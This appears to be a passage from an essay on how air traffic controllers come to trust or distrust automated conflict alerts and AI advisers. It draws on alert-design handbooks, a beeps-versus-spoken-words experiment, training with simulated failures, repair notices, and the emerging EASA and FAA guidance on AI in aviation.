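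Suppose the alert for the two crossing airliners appears 75 seconds before they would lose separation, when they are about 18 miles apart. The controller has already told the second airliner to descend, so she silences the alert. If the pilot misheard and is still at 35,000 feet after 30 seconds, the alert returns when the aircraft are about 13 miles apart. She can therefore be right to dismiss the first alert and still be warned if the airliner doesn't descend.

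Facilities can also switch alerts off in whole areas, such as airspace reserved for military exercises. The FAA team wanted facilities to look for candidate areas in records of the alerts that controllers silence by hand. If controllers keep silencing alerts in the same place, the facility can test a rule for that place. The software would then include some of what experienced controllers know about where a tool is weak. Having too many special areas is risky, because a supervisor could activate the wrong one and silence alerts that controllers need.

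Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to reduce unnecessary alerts before making any alert louder. They also wanted it to build and test prototypes, so their designs are proposals without test results.

### The 2025 handbook

The FAA later paid for a handbook on designing alerts, written by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, two anaesthetists at the University of Chicago whose own work involves frequent alarms. It describes 15 properties of a signal, such as how disruptive it is, who receives it, when it stops and how accurate users believe it to be. Designers interview controllers about each property and score the answers to produce a specification. The handbook sorts signals into four priorities, from immediate danger down to equipment faults.

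Its advice on silencing resembles the 2007 proposals. A controller should be able to tell the system that she has dealt with a conflict, and the sound should return if the situation does not improve. The advice would make exceptions for aircraft in formation and for pilots who have agreed to keep each other in sight. The American terminal system already lets controllers suppress a conflict alert until the aircraft actually break the separation minimum, which is much later than the 45 seconds in the 2007 example.

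The handbook also describes a check on areas where facilities have switched alerts off. Reviewers examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set off an alert there, and if they find that an alert would have been appropriate, the facility restores the alerts. Some check like this is needed because an area with alerts switched off produces none, whether it is safe or dangerous.

In one test of the method, controllers used it to evaluate the existing conflict alert. In another, a small union panel designed an alarm for microbursts, which are sudden, violent downdraughts, and its choices matched those of a large sample of controllers at a national meeting. This shows that the panel represented its colleagues' preferences, but not that controllers respond better to the resulting alarm or trust it more accurately.

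Improving one alert may not be enough if others remain poor. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021), an earlier report from the same project, cites experiments in which errors by one automated aid quickly lowered people's trust in up to seven others that had made no mistakes. Lee and See's review, however, found that distrust stayed with the faulty system in simulated plants. The difference may depend on how similar the aids look and sound. If distrust does spread between alerts, an inaccurate altitude warning could lower controllers' trust in an accurate conflict alert at the same desk.

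### Beeps or words

The air traffic control system that Ireland shared with four other countries used the same four beeps to warn of a conflict, an aircraft too near the ground or an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) compared those beeps with a version in which a voice said "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace" twice between two beeps. Of 77 qualified Irish controllers, 38 heard the beeps and 39 heard the words. Each looked at three radar screenshots and marked the aircraft that had caused the alert.

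| Alert | Beeps only | Beeps and words |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
| Low altitude | 3.71 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
| Restricted airspace | 3.09 seconds | 2.68 seconds |
| All three | 3.96 seconds | 2.67 seconds |

The words helped novices and experienced controllers about equally. The gain was largest for conflict alerts, perhaps because the screen did not name that type of alert and the controller had to find two aircraft instead of one. In the 2.6 seconds saved, the two crossing airliners would get about half a mile closer to each other.

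The experiment measured how quickly controllers found the right aircraft, not whether they believed the alert. The controllers had no other traffic to manage. Every alert was genuine, so the experiment could not show whether a voice that says "conflict" about harmless pairs of aircraft dozens of times a day would become more annoying than a beep. Kearney and colleagues estimated that faster responses would raise productivity by 1% a year, worth about €2.7 million across the five countries, but they did not measure how many aircraft controllers handled. The Irish Aviation Authority, which used the system and employed Kearney as a director, funded the work.

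The result may not apply everywhere. According to Ruskin and colleagues, the American terminal system already uses different sounds for different dangers, though the tones for a conflict between two controlled aircraft and a conflict between a controlled and an uncontrolled aircraft differ only in the speed of the beeps. The American en-route system used no sounds, so adding a voice there would be a much larger change.

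### Practising with failures

A service could also train controllers by making the tool fail on purpose in a simulator. The best evidence is Bahner and colleagues' experiment, in which practice with faults the aid missed made students much less likely to overlook the next one but no more careful about checking the aid's diagnoses. Practice with one kind of error may not prepare controllers for the other, so their training would have to include both missed conflicts and unsafe resolution advisories.

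Deliberate failures in training teach controllers what an error looks like, but they can make errors seem more common than they are. Suppose the real tool is wrong once in 200 advisories, and an instructor makes it fail 4 times in a session of 20. With the invented weights used earlier for Guo and Yang's model, a controller who starts at 60% trust would leave the session at about 48%, although the tool is right 99.5% of the time. She would check its advice carefully, or she might stop using it. An instructor could correct this impression by telling her the real error rate and explaining why the session contained so many failures, but it is uncertain whether she would believe the number over her own experience.

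The effect of practice may also fade. The students saw the aid fail again within the same experiment, whereas a controller might work for months before seeing another failure. Sethumadhavan's experiment also suggested that practice does not replace following the traffic.

### Teaching where a tool is weak

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest training people to recognise which situations are hard for the system but easy for them, and which are the reverse. In the earlier example of the tool that was weak on climbing traffic, knowing about the weakness led to 22 more correct decisions per 1,000.

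Some of this training consists of explaining what an alert is for. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe aircraft that fly curved approaches towards parallel runways and, for a moment, head straight at each other. The conflict alert goes off because the software projects their present courses, although both aircraft will soon turn onto separate runways. A controller who does not know how the alert works may count this as an error and trust the alert less everywhere, while one who does know can treat it as a predictable limit of the tool in that place. Training makes the unneeded alert easier to interpret but does not remove the interruption.

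British controllers already learn from colleagues where a tool is unreliable, but formal teaching could correct a mistaken belief that a whole watch shares. It would require counts of the tool's errors in each kind of situation and someone to update them when the software changes, and watches have neither. It also works only if controllers can recognise the situations where the tool is unreliable, which may be impossible if the tool uses machine learning.

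### Repairs, notices and apologies

After an error, engineers may find the cause and fix it, but controllers who aren't told will go on distrusting the advice. A notice could correct this at once. In the earlier example of the tally model, a controller had a success total of 26 and a failure total of 9, so her trust was 74%. Five of those 9 came from a single error. If a notice convinces her that this error cannot happen again, she can subtract those 5, and her trust rises to 87%.

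The controller's trust would rise by the same 13 points even if the repair had not worked. A notice restores warranted trust only to the extent that it is true, and she cannot tell from "the problem has been fixed" whether it is. A better notice would name the situation that caused the error, such as climbing aircraft whose cleared altitude had not reached the probe, and report how the new version performed on past cases of that kind. She could then trust the tool more for those aircraft without changing how much she trusts it for others.

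If the repaired software handles 400 past cases without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.75%. They would need about 6,000 cases without an error to support, with the same confidence, the 99.95% reliability that many controllers wanted. There may not be that many recordings of a rare kind of conflict.

An apology gives even less evidence of reliability. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the robot's apology restored part of the lost trust, though nobody had improved the robot. Control room software that apologised after each error could likewise regain trust that its record did not justify. An apology from the engineers that explains the cause is more useful, but only because of the explanation, which would be just as informative without the apology.

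A truthful notice may also lower trust. A dated notice of where the fault remained would have given the American controller who had to pass on altitude warnings he knew to be wrong a reason to discount those warnings but not the others. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of notice on controllers, so it is unclear how far they would believe one, or whether their checking would change along with their trust.

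### What the regulators ask for

Europe is still preparing binding rules specific to AI in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, numbered 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the public had three months to comment and that the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes requirements for transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life, whatever the technology.

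Those subjects include the measures discussed here, but a general duty of transparency does not specify which of them to use. A manufacturer might try to meet that duty with an overall error rate, a confidence figure for each advisory or a written reason, and these affect users differently. The most useful rule for calibrating trust would require the manufacturer to show that any figure on the display matches the tool's record in the kind of traffic where controllers will use it.

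Bailey explains that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In late May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment* listed only one proposal from that year, which concerned aerodromes. The proposals place no duty on an air traffic service until the agency adopts the rules.

EASA also publishes technical guidance in a concept paper. The second issue covered AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them, which presumably includes resolution advisers. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. An absent controller cannot check advice, so for such systems reliability information, alerts and training would matter much less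 than the reliability of the software itself.

The American document, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), is for people who design and buy tools for the FAA, including human-factors specialists, developers, engineers and programme managers. It covers software that generates alerts, helps to diagnose faults or recommends plans to resolve a conflict, in air traffic control, traffic-flow management and maintenance. TRB's public record of the project, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, describes the purpose as practical advice that would help the FAA avoid known pitfalls. The alert handbook has less official weight because it carries a disclaimer that its views are not the FAA's.

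The closest thing to a required notice in American practice is the FAA's chain of notification for equipment faults that may corrupt the conflict probe's alerts. It predates all of this and is unrelated to AI. The supervisors at the end of that chain are best placed to tell controllers which alerts to doubt.
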